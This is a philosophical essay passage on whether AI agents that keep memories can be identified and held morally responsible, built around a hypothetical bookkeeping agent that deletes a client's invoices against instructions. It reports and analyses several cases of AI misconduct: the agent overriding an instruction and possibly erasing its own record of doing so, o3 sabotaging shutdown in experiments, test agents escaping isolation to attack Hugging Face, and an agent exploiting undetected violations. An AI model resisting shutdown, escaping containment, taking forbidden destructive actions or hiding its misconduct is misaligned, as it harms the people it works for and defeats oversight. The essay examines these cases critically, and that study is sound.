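The table shows whether the thing that answers the bookkeeper on Friday would be responsible for Monday's deletion, assuming AI systems can be responsible at all. The row for Locke also assumes, for the sake of argument, that an agent that reads the note is conscious of the deletion as its own.

| Responsible unit | Memory wiped | Copied to ten instances | Moved to another company's model | Weights retrained, memory kept | Merged with payroll agent's memory |
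|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | Yes, like every other instance | No | No, if new weights make a new model | Yes |
| Instance | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thread | No | Yes, all ten | Yes | Yes | Yes, and for the payroll agent's acts |
| Character | No, though a similar one may appear | Yes, all ten, if each stays in character | Yes, if the new model can play it | Yes, if its outlook survives | Unclear |
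| Group | Yes | Yes, if the ten work together | Yes, if it shares the group's goals | Yes, if it shares the group's goals | Yes |
| Locke's person | No | Yes, all ten | Yes | Yes | Yes, and for the payroll agent's acts |

The instance row is the same throughout because Monday's instance stopped when the job ended, so nothing the firm does to the memory afterwards changes the answer. The character row is full of conditions because Keeling and Street's view depends on how the agent behaves after the change, which nobody could tell from the memory store alone. The thread and Locke rows match here only because of the assumption about consciousness. Without it, none of these agents would be a person in Locke's sense.

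Locke's answer about the wiped memory is the hardest to accept. People cannot usually choose to forget a crime, but the firm can delete a file in a second, and so could an agent with permission to edit its own memory. If the agent deleted the invoices and then its note about doing so, it would be innocent on Locke's account. Locke did say that an act someone has temporarily forgotten can still be his. If a copy of the note survived on a backup drive, the agent could become conscious of the deletion again, so perhaps it would still be responsible. But its guilt would then depend on a backup that nobody may ever restore.

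One problem is that if each of the ten copies is the same person as Monday's agent, then all ten are the same person as each other, yet once they start work, none is conscious of what the others do. Locke treated the day-man and the night-man as two persons for that reason. One could drop identity and say that all ten are responsible without being the same person, as many people would say of the two survivors after the robber's brain operation. But each survivor has the robber's plans and half his brain. Nine of the ten instances might otherwise have spent the week on tax returns, and they would be responsible only because the firm copied a text file.

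On Locke's theory, the tenth instance, the one assigned to the bakery, is no more responsible than the others. It too is a fresh copy of the model that has just read a note. It differs from them only in the job the software has given it, which is irrelevant to responsibility on that theory.

Moving the memory to another company's model is the AI version of Locke's case of the prince who wakes up in the cobbler's body. Locke would hold the new model's agent responsible, since he thinks it doesn't matter what substance does the thinking. But the prince kept his whole conscious life, while the new agent receives only some notes, and the tendency that led to the deletion may remain in the old weights. The new model might have asked before deleting anything. Blaming it would be like blaming a new employee for a mistake in her predecessor's diary, except that the agent reads the "I" in its notes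 as referring to itself.

The merger would make the payroll agent guilty even if it had never made a mistake. The merged agent remembers both histories, and Locke would hold it responsible for everything in them. There were two persons on Monday, and on Friday there is one that is supposedly the same as both. Locke could call this another fatal error, but as with the original one, he would need something other than consciousness to explain what had gone wrong.

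His answer about the retrained weights is easier to defend because it resembles an ordinary judgement about people. Many would say that a reformed man is still guilty of what he did, even if they would now treat him less harshly. The firm would still want to know whether the retraining had removed the tendency to override instructions, and it could not learn that from the memory.

### Thin and thick identity

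A court or regulator may not need to decide between these candidates. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two senses of identifying an AI agent. Thin identity connects an AI's action to a human who may have to answer for it. In the bookkeeping case, account records could connect the deletion to the accounting firm and to the software company that rents out the agent. This requires good records, which people who expect to be sued may prefer not to keep. But it doesn't require anyone to know whether Monday's instance and Friday's are the same agent. The paper compares thin identity to the rules that require banks to identify their customers.

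Thick identity picks out the AI agents themselves by dividing models, instances and threads into lasting units, each with a stable and coherent set of goals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think the law will need thick identity as well, because humans often can't foresee or monitor everything an agent decides to do. A penalty that interfered with the agent's own goals might then prevent harms that no penalty on a human would.

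A penalty works only if it reaches the right agent. In the paper's example, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, then punishing Anna, sending her on an ethics course or making her pay for the damage gives Betty no reason to behave better.

Suppose that each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can stay free to pursue their aims, and may transfer her property to Betty before a court can seize it. Identifying the guilty twin and punishing only her would then not be enough. The paper concludes that a penalty has to fall on both, since for practical purposes the twins are a single agent.

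A penalty deters only if it threatens something the wrongdoer cares about, so whoever imposes it has to know where one set of goals ends and another begins. This argument doesn't assume that either twin deserves anything, or that an AI is conscious. If the bookkeeping agent's goal is that the bakery's ledger be tidy, no matter who tidies it, shutting down one instance doesn't threaten that goal as long as another can finish the job. Shutting it down would threaten its goal if it wanted to do the tidying itself. The paper compares this second kind of goal to wanting to climb Kilimanjaro, which a friend cannot do for you.

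Locke also used identical twins, arguing that it would be plainly unfair to punish one for what the other had done without his knowledge. In the paper's second pair of twins, Anna is not innocent in that way if she helps to hide Betty's crimes. But the recommendation would be the same if Anna had done nothing on this occasion except share Betty's goals. Locke and many other people would object to that, so a unit that is useful for deterrence may be the wrong one to blame.

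There is some evidence about whether models distinguish between themselves and their copies. In 2025 Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 initial experiments. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that had already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib take this to suggest that at least some models extend their self-interested concern to their copies. This is possible, but models have also learned from human stories about death, and their response to "you will never run again" may reflect those stories more than any settled view about which copies count as themselves.

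### Counting the culprits in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although the test was meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Thin identity is fairly easy to establish here, because OpenAI was running the agents however many culprits there were. Counting the culprits is harder. If each instance is responsible for what it did, there were about 700. If the model is responsible and all the agents ran on the same one, there was one culprit, which includes the roughly 500 agents that did not take part. If the attackers are responsible as a group, there was also one culprit, but it is unclear which agents belonged to it. An agent that passed on a useful message and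 then stayed out of the attack might be an accomplice or a bystander, depending on what it was trying to achieve.

The threads are also hard to count because the agents read each other's messages. If each agent kept its own record, there were as many threads as agents. But an agent that relied on another's account of earlier events took over part of that agent's context, and Chalmers's threads continue when context is passed on in this way. No one has said how much text two agents must share to be on the same thread.

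*How to Count AIs* describes a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit to it. The court ordered both to pay child support. That may have been the best way to provide for the child, but it made one man support a child who was not his. Treating all 1,200 agents as culprits would repeat this on a larger scale. Whether it would be unfair to the 500 depends on whether anything can be unfair to an AI agent. In any case, it would be a poor deterrent, because a penalty that an agent expects whether or not it joins an attack gives it no reason to stay out.

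### An agent that would be easier to identify

Alexander and Simon think a robot would be easier to identify if it ran entirely on hardware that no other system used and could not be backed up. These conditions would remove much of the confusion that the bookkeeping agent causes. The robot's owner could not copy its memory to ten others. The model, the instance and the thread would also coincide, because only one set of weights would be running on one machine with one continuous record. If the robot deleted the bakery's invoices on Monday, the bookkeeper could point to the machine that did it on Friday.

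Switching the robot off for the night would not make it a different robot. Alexander and Simon argue that a pause is consistent with a system's continued existence if its weights and state are preserved, and they note that digital systems already pause briefly between clock cycles. On this view, the bookkeeping agent posed a problem because Monday's instance left so little behind and anything could pick up what it left, not because of the gap between Monday and Friday.

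The conditions would be inconvenient for the accounting firm, which would lose the robot's records of its clients if the hardware failed and could not start a second robot with the same experience to handle extra work. The conditions also leave some of the harder cases open, because an engineer could still retrain the robot's weights or wipe its memory. If she wiped it on Thursday night, the bookkeeper would find the same machine at the desk on Friday, but Locke would have to say that it was not the person who deleted the invoices.

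## Is an agent that remembers a fit target of moral blame?

Suppose the accounting firm replaces its rented agent with a robot like the one Alexander and Simon describe, which has its own hardware and no backup. On Monday the robot deletes the bakery's invoices against instructions, and on Friday it says so and apologises. The bookkeeper now knows which machine did it, and it is in front of her. She may still wonder whether resenting it makes any more sense than resenting a jammed printer.

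### What moral responsibility requires

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, trace two conditions of responsibility to Aristotle. An agent must control its actions and be aware of what it is doing. The robot seems to have had control on Monday, since nothing forced it to delete the invoices and it could have archived them instead. Its memory of the deletion doesn't affect how much control it had, because the memory formed afterward.

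Memory matters more for the second condition. To know that it was disobeying, the robot needed the instruction in its context window when it issued the command. If the instruction had dropped out, the robot would have acted in ignorance, and no note written afterwards could change that. But if the robot had wrongly deleted another client's invoices in March and read its record of the mistake on Monday morning, it would have had much less excuse for assuming that similar invoices were duplicates.

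Most philosophers add that a responsible agent must be able to respond to moral reasons. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) divides this into three abilities, using the example of Aleks, who can walk home by a quick path and injure a bystander or take a slower one and injure nobody. He must recognize that the injury matters morally and count it as a reason against the quick path. He must also be able to take the slow path for that reason, and to choose differently if the reasons were different.

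Language models seem to have at least some of the first ability. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of how models and people judge patients with habits such as smoking and drinking, found that the models rated patients' responsibility for their behaviour almost exactly as people did. Both held patients less responsible for their illness if the patients had given up the habit after the diagnosis. But the models resisted saying that anyone was at fault. Answering questions about patients is also much easier than holding back from a deletion in the middle of a job. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models can write morally appropriate text but lack moral competence if this includes motivation and concern for others.

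Episodic memory can give an agent reasons, but not the ability to respond to them. D.B., who could recollect nothing he had ever done, could presumably still see that pushing someone would hurt. Semler does think a moral agent needs access consciousness, meaning that the information in its mental states is available for reasoning and memory. A robot that could not keep an instruction available long enough to compare it with a planned command could not follow the instruction for any reason. But the robot needs to keep the instruction available only until the job is done, and it could do that with no record of last week.

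Finally, people usually address blame to someone they expect to understand it and reply. Memory helps most with this condition. The robot can confirm what it did, and next week it can still act on its apology. But the cases of Wilson and Madison suggest that an agent may not need to remember its act if it can retain what others tell it about the act.

### The participant and the objective attitude

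P. F. Strawson's contrast between the participant and objective attitudes can help us ask whether anyone can sensibly address blame to the robot. Someone who takes the participant attitude is open to resentment, gratitude and hurt feelings, which respond to the good or ill will another person shows. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* explains that Strawson also recognised indignation on someone else's behalf, and guilt and remorse, which respond to the quality of one's own will. Frustration and disappointment belong to the objective attitude, so the bookkeeper can be thoroughly frustrated with the robot without blaming it.

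Strawson describes two kinds of consideration that make people give up resentment. The first is that the person did not know what he was doing or could not help it. His action then shows no ill will, but others can still resent him for other actions. The second concerns the person himself. As The Open University explains in its guide to the essay, he may have been temporarily not fully responsible, or he may be a child or an addict. Strawson thinks the objective attitude is appropriate toward someone like a child or an addict. One can fight such a person or even negotiate with him, but only pretend to reason with him.

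If the instruction had dropped out of the robot's context window, the robot would have an excuse of the first kind. It is harder to say whether every AI agent has a permanent excuse of the second kind.

Strawson's remark about reasoning makes this less obvious. The bookkeeper could point out to the robot that the bakery pays the same rent every month, so equal amounts are not evidence of duplication. The robot might agree and then find three other clients with the same pattern. She would not have been pretending to reason with it, since a bad argument might well have had a different result.

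But for resentment to be fitting, the deletion would have to show ill will or indifference towards her or the bakery. A fluent account of Monday is weak evidence of either, because models readily make up explanations of what they have done. The apology doesn't settle the matter either, since the robot may produce the words without the remorse that an apology normally expresses among people. People often resent wrongdoers more for feeling no remorse, so its absence on one occasion is no excuse. If the robot could never feel remorse about anything, that would be a stronger reason to doubt that resentment is fitting.

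People's actual reactions don't settle the question either. Engineers will study the robot as a mechanism, but Strawson noted that anyone can take the objective attitude to a normal adult for a while, if only for relief from the strain of involvement. And a user who shouts at a chatbot may be making the same mistake as someone who shouts at a printer.

Gogoshin, in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), notes that philosophers who follow Strawson usually exclude robots from the moral community. She looks at what people do when they hold each other responsible, and argues that robots that follow moral rules can meet a behavioural standard for membership. If Gogoshin is right, the bookkeeper would have a reason to correct the robot as she might correct a colleague. It is less clear that she would have a reason to resent the robot, since resentment concerns the will behind the behaviour.

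She might do best to argue with the robot about the invoices and direct her resentment at someone else. Strawson allowed for a mixture of attitudes towards young children, who are not yet capable of full moral relationships but are developing that capacity. The mixture is harder to justify for a robot that nobody expects to develop it.

### Punishing something that cannot suffer

In a 2007 paper on autonomous weapons, Robert Sparrow argued that a machine cannot be responsible because it cannot suffer. According to Hakli and Mäkelä in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), he reasoned that we can hold someone responsible only if we can at least conceive of rewarding or punishing them. Locke set a similar condition when he restricted persons to beings capable of happiness and misery.

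Sparrow's argument works against some forms of punishment, but people can blame someone without punishing them. An employer can resent a trainee and say nothing, and people blame dictators who died long ago. Sparrow could reply that the trainee and the dictator were at least the kind of being that can suffer. That is true, but Sparrow would then have to explain why only that kind of being can be at fault.

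In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human being but has no experiences. Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that such a creature would not be a moral agent, even if it gave to charity, betrayed its friends and did everything else that people praise or blame. She argues that it would need to know what pain feels like to understand what it means to hurt someone. If a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, the zombie will move, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. In her view, its "values" could only be items on a list with numerical weights.

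Véliz does not require an agent to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because she has felt other pains. But an algorithm, in Véliz's view, has felt no pain from which it could understand anyone else's. She therefore thinks locking up a robot would be "mere staging", and she worries that blaming it would let the people who designed and deployed it escape blame.

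Some of Véliz's supporting claims describe older systems better than current ones. She writes that no one can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that a killer robot cannot become a pacifist. timfduffy says that language models can be persuaded and that the strength of the argument matters. Models also refuse some requests on moral grounds. But these changes do not affect Véliz's main argument, which she applies even to a zombie that imitates a person perfectly.

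Semler's reply does address it, by distinguishing knowing what pain feels like from the rest of what people know about pain. An agent that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for an agent to know its obligations. If the agent believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps the stranger for that reason, it has acted for a moral reason and others can rightly praise it. Praise meant only to make it happy would be out of place.

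On this account, the zombie that moves its foot because the woman wants the pain to stop has responded to her reason. That seems right, but there is still disagreement about whether anything can want something without feeling anything. Semler gives the example of Thea, who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard. Wanting the marker need not feel like anything, but Thea wants it only because she wants to share her knowledge, and she may want that because of something she enjoys or cares about. Semler argues that even these deeper desires need not involve feeling, but the example is less convincing for them than for the marker. Véliz's claim is about ultimate values, so Semler hasn't refuted it.

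Véliz also discusses psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent yet feel no guilt or sympathy. She takes them to show that greater intelligence would not make an algorithm a moral agent. Semler suggests that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents. Either way, psychopaths feel pain and pleasure, so the example does not show what sentience itself contributes to moral agency.

Neither Véliz nor Semler gives memory of one's own acts a special role. On Véliz's view, a perfect record of the harm to the bakery would only be another item on the robot's list. Semler's view implies that the robot could have been responsible on Monday, before it had written anything down.

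### Values that engineers chose

Arguments against robot responsibility are often based on a capacity that robots lack. Hakli and Mäkelä observe that roboticists can reply that they will build it into the next generation. The two philosophers therefore assume for the sake of argument that future robots have all the capacities usually cited, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values. They argue that such robots might still not be responsible, because of how they acquired these capacities.

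Hakli and Mäkelä rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who thinks that whether an agent is autonomous depends partly on its history. In his best-known example, Ann is an extremely hard-working philosopher who has chosen to live that way. Her colleague Beth cares about other things, until their dean has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now thinks like Ann and works as hard, but her devotion to philosophy is not her own in the way Ann's is. A robot's engineers chose its values too, so Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that the robot would not be responsible for acting on them.

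The example is persuasive partly because Beth had values of her own and the brainwashers destroyed them. A new robot has no values to destroy, so it is more like a child, who also gets her first values from other people. Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values, becomes a mercenary, and later rejects those values and becomes a peace activist. Few people would say he bore no responsibility for what he did as a mercenary. To keep their conclusion, Hakli and Mäkelä need a difference between training a model and bringing up a child. One possible difference is that a company can specify a model's values in advance and test for them, while even a tyrannical father is raising a child who can argue with him.

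This is the only argument against blame that a remembered past might help answer. If a robot could look back over years of work, question the values it started with and change them, its later values might owe enough to its own history to count as its own. Copying its records into a new robot would not make those values the new robot's own, since it would have been given them ready-made, as Beth was. When the bookkeeping agent writes a note about some invoices, it is not reconsidering its values. In Tallam's experiment, stored memories changed how an agent behaved, but they did so by recording what users liked.

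In their 2019 paper, Hakli and Mäkelä also reject some philosophers' compromise view that a robot and the people who work with it can together form a moral agent, with the robot bearing part of the responsibility. They argue that if a robot cannot be a moral agent, it cannot be partly responsible either. If they are right, the bookkeeper could not assign the robot even a tenth of the blame.

### Taking an act as one's own

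Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be responsible. He holds that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Such an agent's thoughts must mean something to it, and it must be able to take its actions as its own. A thermometer that reads 22°C fails the first test because the reading means something only to the people who use it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake. Keshet thinks a model's output is like the thermometer's reading in this respect.

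He also denies that a model chooses between alternatives. The software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, but this randomness does not make the model the author of its answer. He does not think that models that write out several lines of reasoning and select the best are choosing either, because they select by likelihood, consistency or a score and do not recognise reasons as reasons.

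Keshet is right that randomness would not make a model responsible. But his description of how models work does not show that they lack commitments, since a description of a brain in terms of cells firing would not mention commitments either. He also says that training uses human text and that sampling plays no part in it, which is true only of the first stage. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises outputs the model has produced. His claim that a model's computation involves no self-reference or ownership is too strong, given Lindsey's finding that a model partly relied on its earlier internal activity to judge whether it had meant to say a word, though doing that is much less than standing by a decision.

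Keshet's idea of taking an action as one's own comes closer to Locke than anything else in the recent debate. He gives the example of a person who makes a promise and can later recognise whether she has kept it, which requires some kind of memory. A robot's memory store could keep the words of a promise from Monday to Friday, but Keshet would presumably say that the stored words mean something to the bookkeeper but not to the robot. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) mentions a similar argument, drawn from Strawson and Hannah Arendt, that only a being others can hold accountable is the author of what it produces.

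### Arguments for holding agents responsible

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that there can be moral agents without minds. As Véliz explains their view, an agent is morally accountable for a good or evil if it is the source of the action that causes it. To be morally responsible as well, it must have had the right intentions. Floridi and Sanders use "accountable" in a weaker sense than David Shoemaker does, for whom it means that others may blame or sanction the agent. On their view, the robot could be accountable for the loss of the invoices even if it had no intention of causing harm.

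Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as open to praise or blame. Floridi and Sanders's distinction is still useful because the firm can take the robot off the bakery's account without deciding whether it meant to do wrong. But the distinction gives the bookkeeper no reason to blame the robot. To blame it, she would have to show that it had the kind of intentions that blame requires.

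List (2021) compares AI systems to corporations in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He holds that an intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. He meets these conditions when he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it. A company can meet them too. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with goals, and List thinks that if a good explanation needs these goals, we have a provisional reason to believe they are real. The same reasoning applies to an AI system if we can explain its behaviour only by what it believes and wants.

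This does not yet make a company or a robot a moral agent; List regards moral agency as a more demanding standard. He points out that adult humans can also reason about what they ought to do, and he tentatively suggests that AI systems could meet the standard under certain conditions. The best explanation of the robot's deletion might well be its goal of tidying the ledger and its belief that the invoices were duplicates. The bookkeeper would still have to ask whether the robot could have judged the deletion to be wrong and refrained for that reason.

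Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that corporations are the wrong model for AI agents because of the differences between them. One difference, which Semler also notes, is that corporations have conscious members. Someone who thinks responsibility requires consciousness could therefore accept that a company is responsible and deny that a robot is. Hakli and Mäkelä go further and doubt that groups are responsible in their own right, since a group remains under its members' control.

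The comparison does weaken the case for tying responsibility to memory. Suppose a chemical company poisoned a river forty years ago, everyone who worked there then has left, and a fire has destroyed its archives. People who think companies can be blamed would be unlikely to say that the fire absolved it.

timfduffy makes a more direct case for blaming language models. He argues that they can take reasons into account, and that they have about as much free will as people do. Genes, environment and chance determine what a person does, while weights, context and chance determine what a model does. If blame requires a human kind of consciousness, he has no idea whether models qualify. But he gives more weight to whether treating an agent as responsible leads it to choose well, and he thinks it would do so for models.

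The comparison timfduffy draws between people and models is a fair reply to anyone who says that a model cannot be responsible because something else determined its output. His other argument is weaker, because even if it is useful to tell a model that it is responsible, that would not make the model deserve blame. Most people also seem to blame for reasons other than usefulness. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) cites psychological research suggesting that their judgements of responsibility owe more to a desire for retribution than to deterrence. But timfduffy does not want retribution, and he opposes using responsibility to justify rewards or punishments for models. He would rather have models that want to be good than models that behave well because it benefits them. Anyone who agreed with him could tell the robot that it had done wrong, but would not punish it.

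### Ward's conditions for being a person

Whether an AI system could be a person is a broader question than whether it deserves blame for a particular act. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) proposes three necessary conditions for personhood: agency, theory of mind and self-awareness. A system has agency if it adapts its behaviour across many environments to achieve coherent goals. A system with a theory of mind can form beliefs about other agents' beliefs and use language to communicate with them.

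Ward divides self-awareness into four abilities: knowing facts about oneself, recognising that they apply to oneself, learning about one's own mind by introspection, and reflecting on one's goals in a way that can change them. The philosopher John Perry illustrated the difference between the first two. He followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the one making the mess. The robot might likewise read that "the assistant on the bakery account" had deleted some invoices and start looking for the culprit.

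Ward quotes Locke's definition of a person but does not include memory of one's own past among his own conditions. He treats identity over time as important but unclear for systems that can run as exact copies. He found the evidence inconclusive on whether any current system was a person. For example, models did well on some tests of theory of mind, but their results depended heavily on how researchers worded the questions. He knew of no test for the last form of self-awareness, reflection that leads an agent to change its goals. That ability matters a great deal to blame, because people who blame someone usually want him to see what was wrong with what he did and to change, not just to give an accurate account of it.

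Ward's list also omits sentience. Alexander and Simon observe that legal and philosophical accounts of personhood usually cite sentience and the capacity for self-governance, and they judge that current language models do not qualify. By that standard, a robot could pass all of Ward's tests and still not be a person.

### Two robots that did the same thing

To isolate what memory contributes, suppose the firm has two identical robots, each with its own hardware and clients. On Monday, each deletes a client's invoices, for the same reasons and against the same instruction. The first robot keeps its record of the deletion. On Thursday night, a fault erases the second robot's record and changes nothing else. The table shows which of them would be to blame on Friday.

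| View | Who is to blame on Friday? |
|---|---|
| Locke | Only the first, if it is conscious of the deletion as its own |
| Smith | Both, if they had reasons that it makes sense to ask them to defend |
| P. F. Strawson | Both, if they are capable of good or ill will |
| Sparrow | Neither, because neither can suffer |
| Véliz | Neither, because neither can feel |
| Hakli and Mäkelä | Neither, because engineers gave both their values |
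| Keshet | Neither, because neither can commit itself to an act |
| Semler | Both, if they can respond to moral reasons |
| Floridi and Sanders | Both are accountable, but responsible only if they had the right intentions |
| List | Both, if they are moral agents |
| timfduffy | Both, though someone must tell the second what it did |

Only Locke distinguishes between the robots, and only if the first is conscious of the deletion as its own. On the other views, blame depends on what the robots were like when they acted or on what kind of thing they are, and the fault on Thursday night changed neither. Even if blameworthiness can fade, as Khoury and Matheson think, the second robot is still as ready to delete invoices as the first.

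The bookkeeper will still have an easier conversation with the first robot, because the second may deny the deletion until she shows it the ledger's log. Once it has read the log, the second robot can explain, apologise and look for a backup about as well as the first.

The result changes if the robots differ before they act. Suppose both wrongly deleted invoices in March, and by Monday only the first still had a record of it. If both then do it again, the first has ignored a warning that the second lacked. Any view that allows robots to be blamed could treat the first as more blameworthy. But the warning need not come from a robot's own past, since a copy of the first robot's record would have warned the second just as well.

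A promise is different because it binds only the robot that made it. Suppose each robot had promised the bookkeeper in March that it would always ask before deleting anything. If a fault had erased the second robot's record of its own promise, it could still learn of the first robot's promise from that robot's record, but it would have some excuse for not asking on Monday. The first robot could read the promise as its own and would have no such excuse, provided that it can make a promise at all.

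## Do sanctions and corrective feedback work on agents that remember?

Like Schlick, some later philosophers have held that blame is justified by the good it does. In "Free-Will, Praise and Blame" (1961), J. J. C. Smart considers a schoolboy who has not done his homework. If the boy is too slow to understand the work, threatening him will not help. If he is lazy, a threat may get the homework done next time, so the schoolmaster can sensibly hold him responsible. Smart thinks this is true even if the boy's laziness had causes outside his control, because threats can still affect it.

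On this view, the bookkeeper can ask whether blaming an AI agent will protect other clients' invoices without settling whether it feels remorse. Suppose she tells the rented agent off on Friday, and it apologises and promises to be more careful. Unless the software saves something from the conversation, the next instance will be just as likely to delete invoices. A child usually learns from a telling-off without anyone writing it down, but an AI agent can't carry the lesson forward unless someone has built a way to store it.

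Memory therefore matters to Smart for a different reason than it did to Locke. Locke used consciousness of the past to identify the culprit, while Smart cares whether anything, such as memory, carries the effect of the blame forward.

### Blame as training in moral reasons

Smart's account seems to fit dogs as well as schoolboys, since a scolding can change a dog's conduct too. Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer have defended more demanding versions. Vargas argues in *Building Better Beings* (2013) that the practice of praising and blaming is worth keeping because, over time, it makes people better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. McGeer adds that people keep this ability partly because others go on expecting things of them and complaining when they fall short. Such a complaint also invites a reply that may show it was mistaken, which a dog cannot give.

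The usual objection is that such views treat blame as a way of managing people. A woman who resents a friend's betrayal is not trying to improve him, and she might resent him just as much if he were dying. If she used her anger to change his behaviour, she would be taking what P. F. Strawson called the objective attitude toward him. Vargas replies by separating the reasons for having a practice from the reasons people act on within it. A referee, for example, awards a penalty because a player committed a foul, but the game has penalties because they make it better. Likewise, the woman can resent the betrayal simply because it was a betrayal, and the practice of resentment may still be worth having because it leads people to treat each other better.

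This is a good reply for people. The practice probably works only if the anger is sincere, and people would soon stop taking blame seriously if it often fell on the innocent. But neither point carries over easily to AI agents. Suppose the firm writes a false note into an agent's memory store, blaming the agent for deleting invoices it never touched. The agent may well accept the note and be more careful from then on. If no other agent hears about the lie, there is no shared practice for it to damage. Most people would say that the firm had made the agent safer, but not that it had blamed the agent justly.

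Gogoshin relies on a forward-looking idea to argue that robots could belong to the moral community. She thinks the agency that ordinary blame reflects and cultivates is less demanding than philosophers have supposed, and that some robots could have it. She accepts that such robots would still have deficits, but suggests that other forms of accountability could make up for these deficits and should also be available for humans who have them.

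McGeer's and Vargas's emphasis on reasons suggests that, after telling the agent about the bakery's monthly rent, the bookkeeper could test whether it had grasped the point by checking that it is also careful with receipts and bank statements. An agent that had only learned to leave invoices alone might delete the receipts the following week.

### Three routes of correction

There are three main ways to correct an agent. The company that trained the model can change its weights, for instance by rewarding and penalising outputs. The firm using the agent can write a lesson in the memory store. Or it can leave both unchanged and take something away from the agent, such as its budget or its permission to delete files. These corrections differ in whether they survive a reset, in which someone wipes the memory store and starts a fresh instance.

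| Correction | After a reset | After a move to another company's model | Effect on other instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the weights | Survives | Lost | Reaches every instance that runs on the new weights |
| Writing a lesson to the memory store | Lost, unless someone kept a copy | Survives, if the new model can use it | None, unless they share the store or receive a copy |
| Removing a permission or resource | Survives | Survives, if the limit applies to the account | None, unless they share the account |

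Retraining lasts longest in the sense that the accounting firm cannot undo it by deleting a file. But the firm cannot retrain a model it only rents. Retraining can also change more than anyone intended, as it did with the model that learned to delete files and became malicious in unrelated conversations. And a retrained agent may have no record of what it did wrong, like a person who behaves better without knowing that he ever behaved badly.

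A lesson in the memory store is cheaper, and the bookkeeper can read and correct it. But it works only if the software finds it at the right moment and the model gives it enough weight. Removing the agent's permission to delete files would keep it from deleting the invoices even if it had forgotten everything. The agent itself would be no better, though, and might repeat the mistake if the firm restored the permission. Even without the permission, it might do the same damage another way, such as by overwriting the invoices with blank files.

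Not all of these corrections are sanctions. If the firm takes the permission away because of Monday's deletion, and this leaves the agent worse off, it has sanctioned the agent. If it takes the same permission away from all its agents as a precaution, it has not punished any of them. The "penalties" that developers speak of in training are numbers that a procedure uses to adjust the weights. They need not leave the model worse off, and the instance that produced the bad output has usually stopped running by the time the weights change.

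### Writing down what went wrong

*Reflexion* (Shinn and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that written lessons can help. When an agent failed at a task, the model wrote a short criticism of its attempt, and the software put this in the context window for the next try. With GPT-4, the method solved 91% of a set of Python programming problems without changing the model's weights, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

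Retrying the same task is the easiest case, because the lesson is bound to be relevant. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether lessons from one task help with others. After each task, a model judged whether the agent had succeeded and wrote down general advice for later tasks. In a simulated online shop, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 46.5% of its tasks when it stored lessons only from its successes and 49.7% when it also stored lessons from its failures, a small gain of about six tasks out of 187. Adding failures to another memory method, which was designed for successes, lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%. A record of a failure therefore has to help the agent do something different, not just show that something went wrong.

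These agents were trying to succeed and did not know how. The bookkeeping agent's mistake about duplicates was partly like this, and a note about monthly rent might be enough to fix it. But the agent also had an instruction to delete nothing. Sanctions are supposed to help with an agent that knows the rule and has something to gain by breaking it.

### An invented example of deterrence

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent can gain 10 points by breaking a rule, but has a 0.5 probability of being caught and losing 30 points. An agent that knows this expects to lose 0.5 × 30 = 15 points in penalties per violation. Breaking the rule would leave it 5 points worse off on average, so it refrains. It does not need to have broken the rule before or to remember anything about its past, because it can learn all this by reading the rulebook.

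A second agent can learn about the penalty only from experience. It breaks the rule until it receives a penalty, which takes two violations on average. After that, it refrains in the 40% of episodes when its software retrieves the record of the penalty and offends again in the other 60%. If further penalties do not make the record easier to find, it will commit about 60 violations over the next 100 episodes, gaining 600 points from them and losing 900 in about 30 penalties.

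This agent is 300 points worse off, but it keeps offending. For an agent of this kind, better retrieval would reduce violations much more than harsher punishment would. Doubling the penalty would double its loss and leave the number of violations at about 60, while raising the retrieval rate to 90% would cut the number to about 10.

Retrieval could also encourage violations. Half of the agent's violations go undetected, and its memory store may contain records of those too. If the search returns one of them, the agent could conclude that breaking the rule earns 10 points without a penalty.

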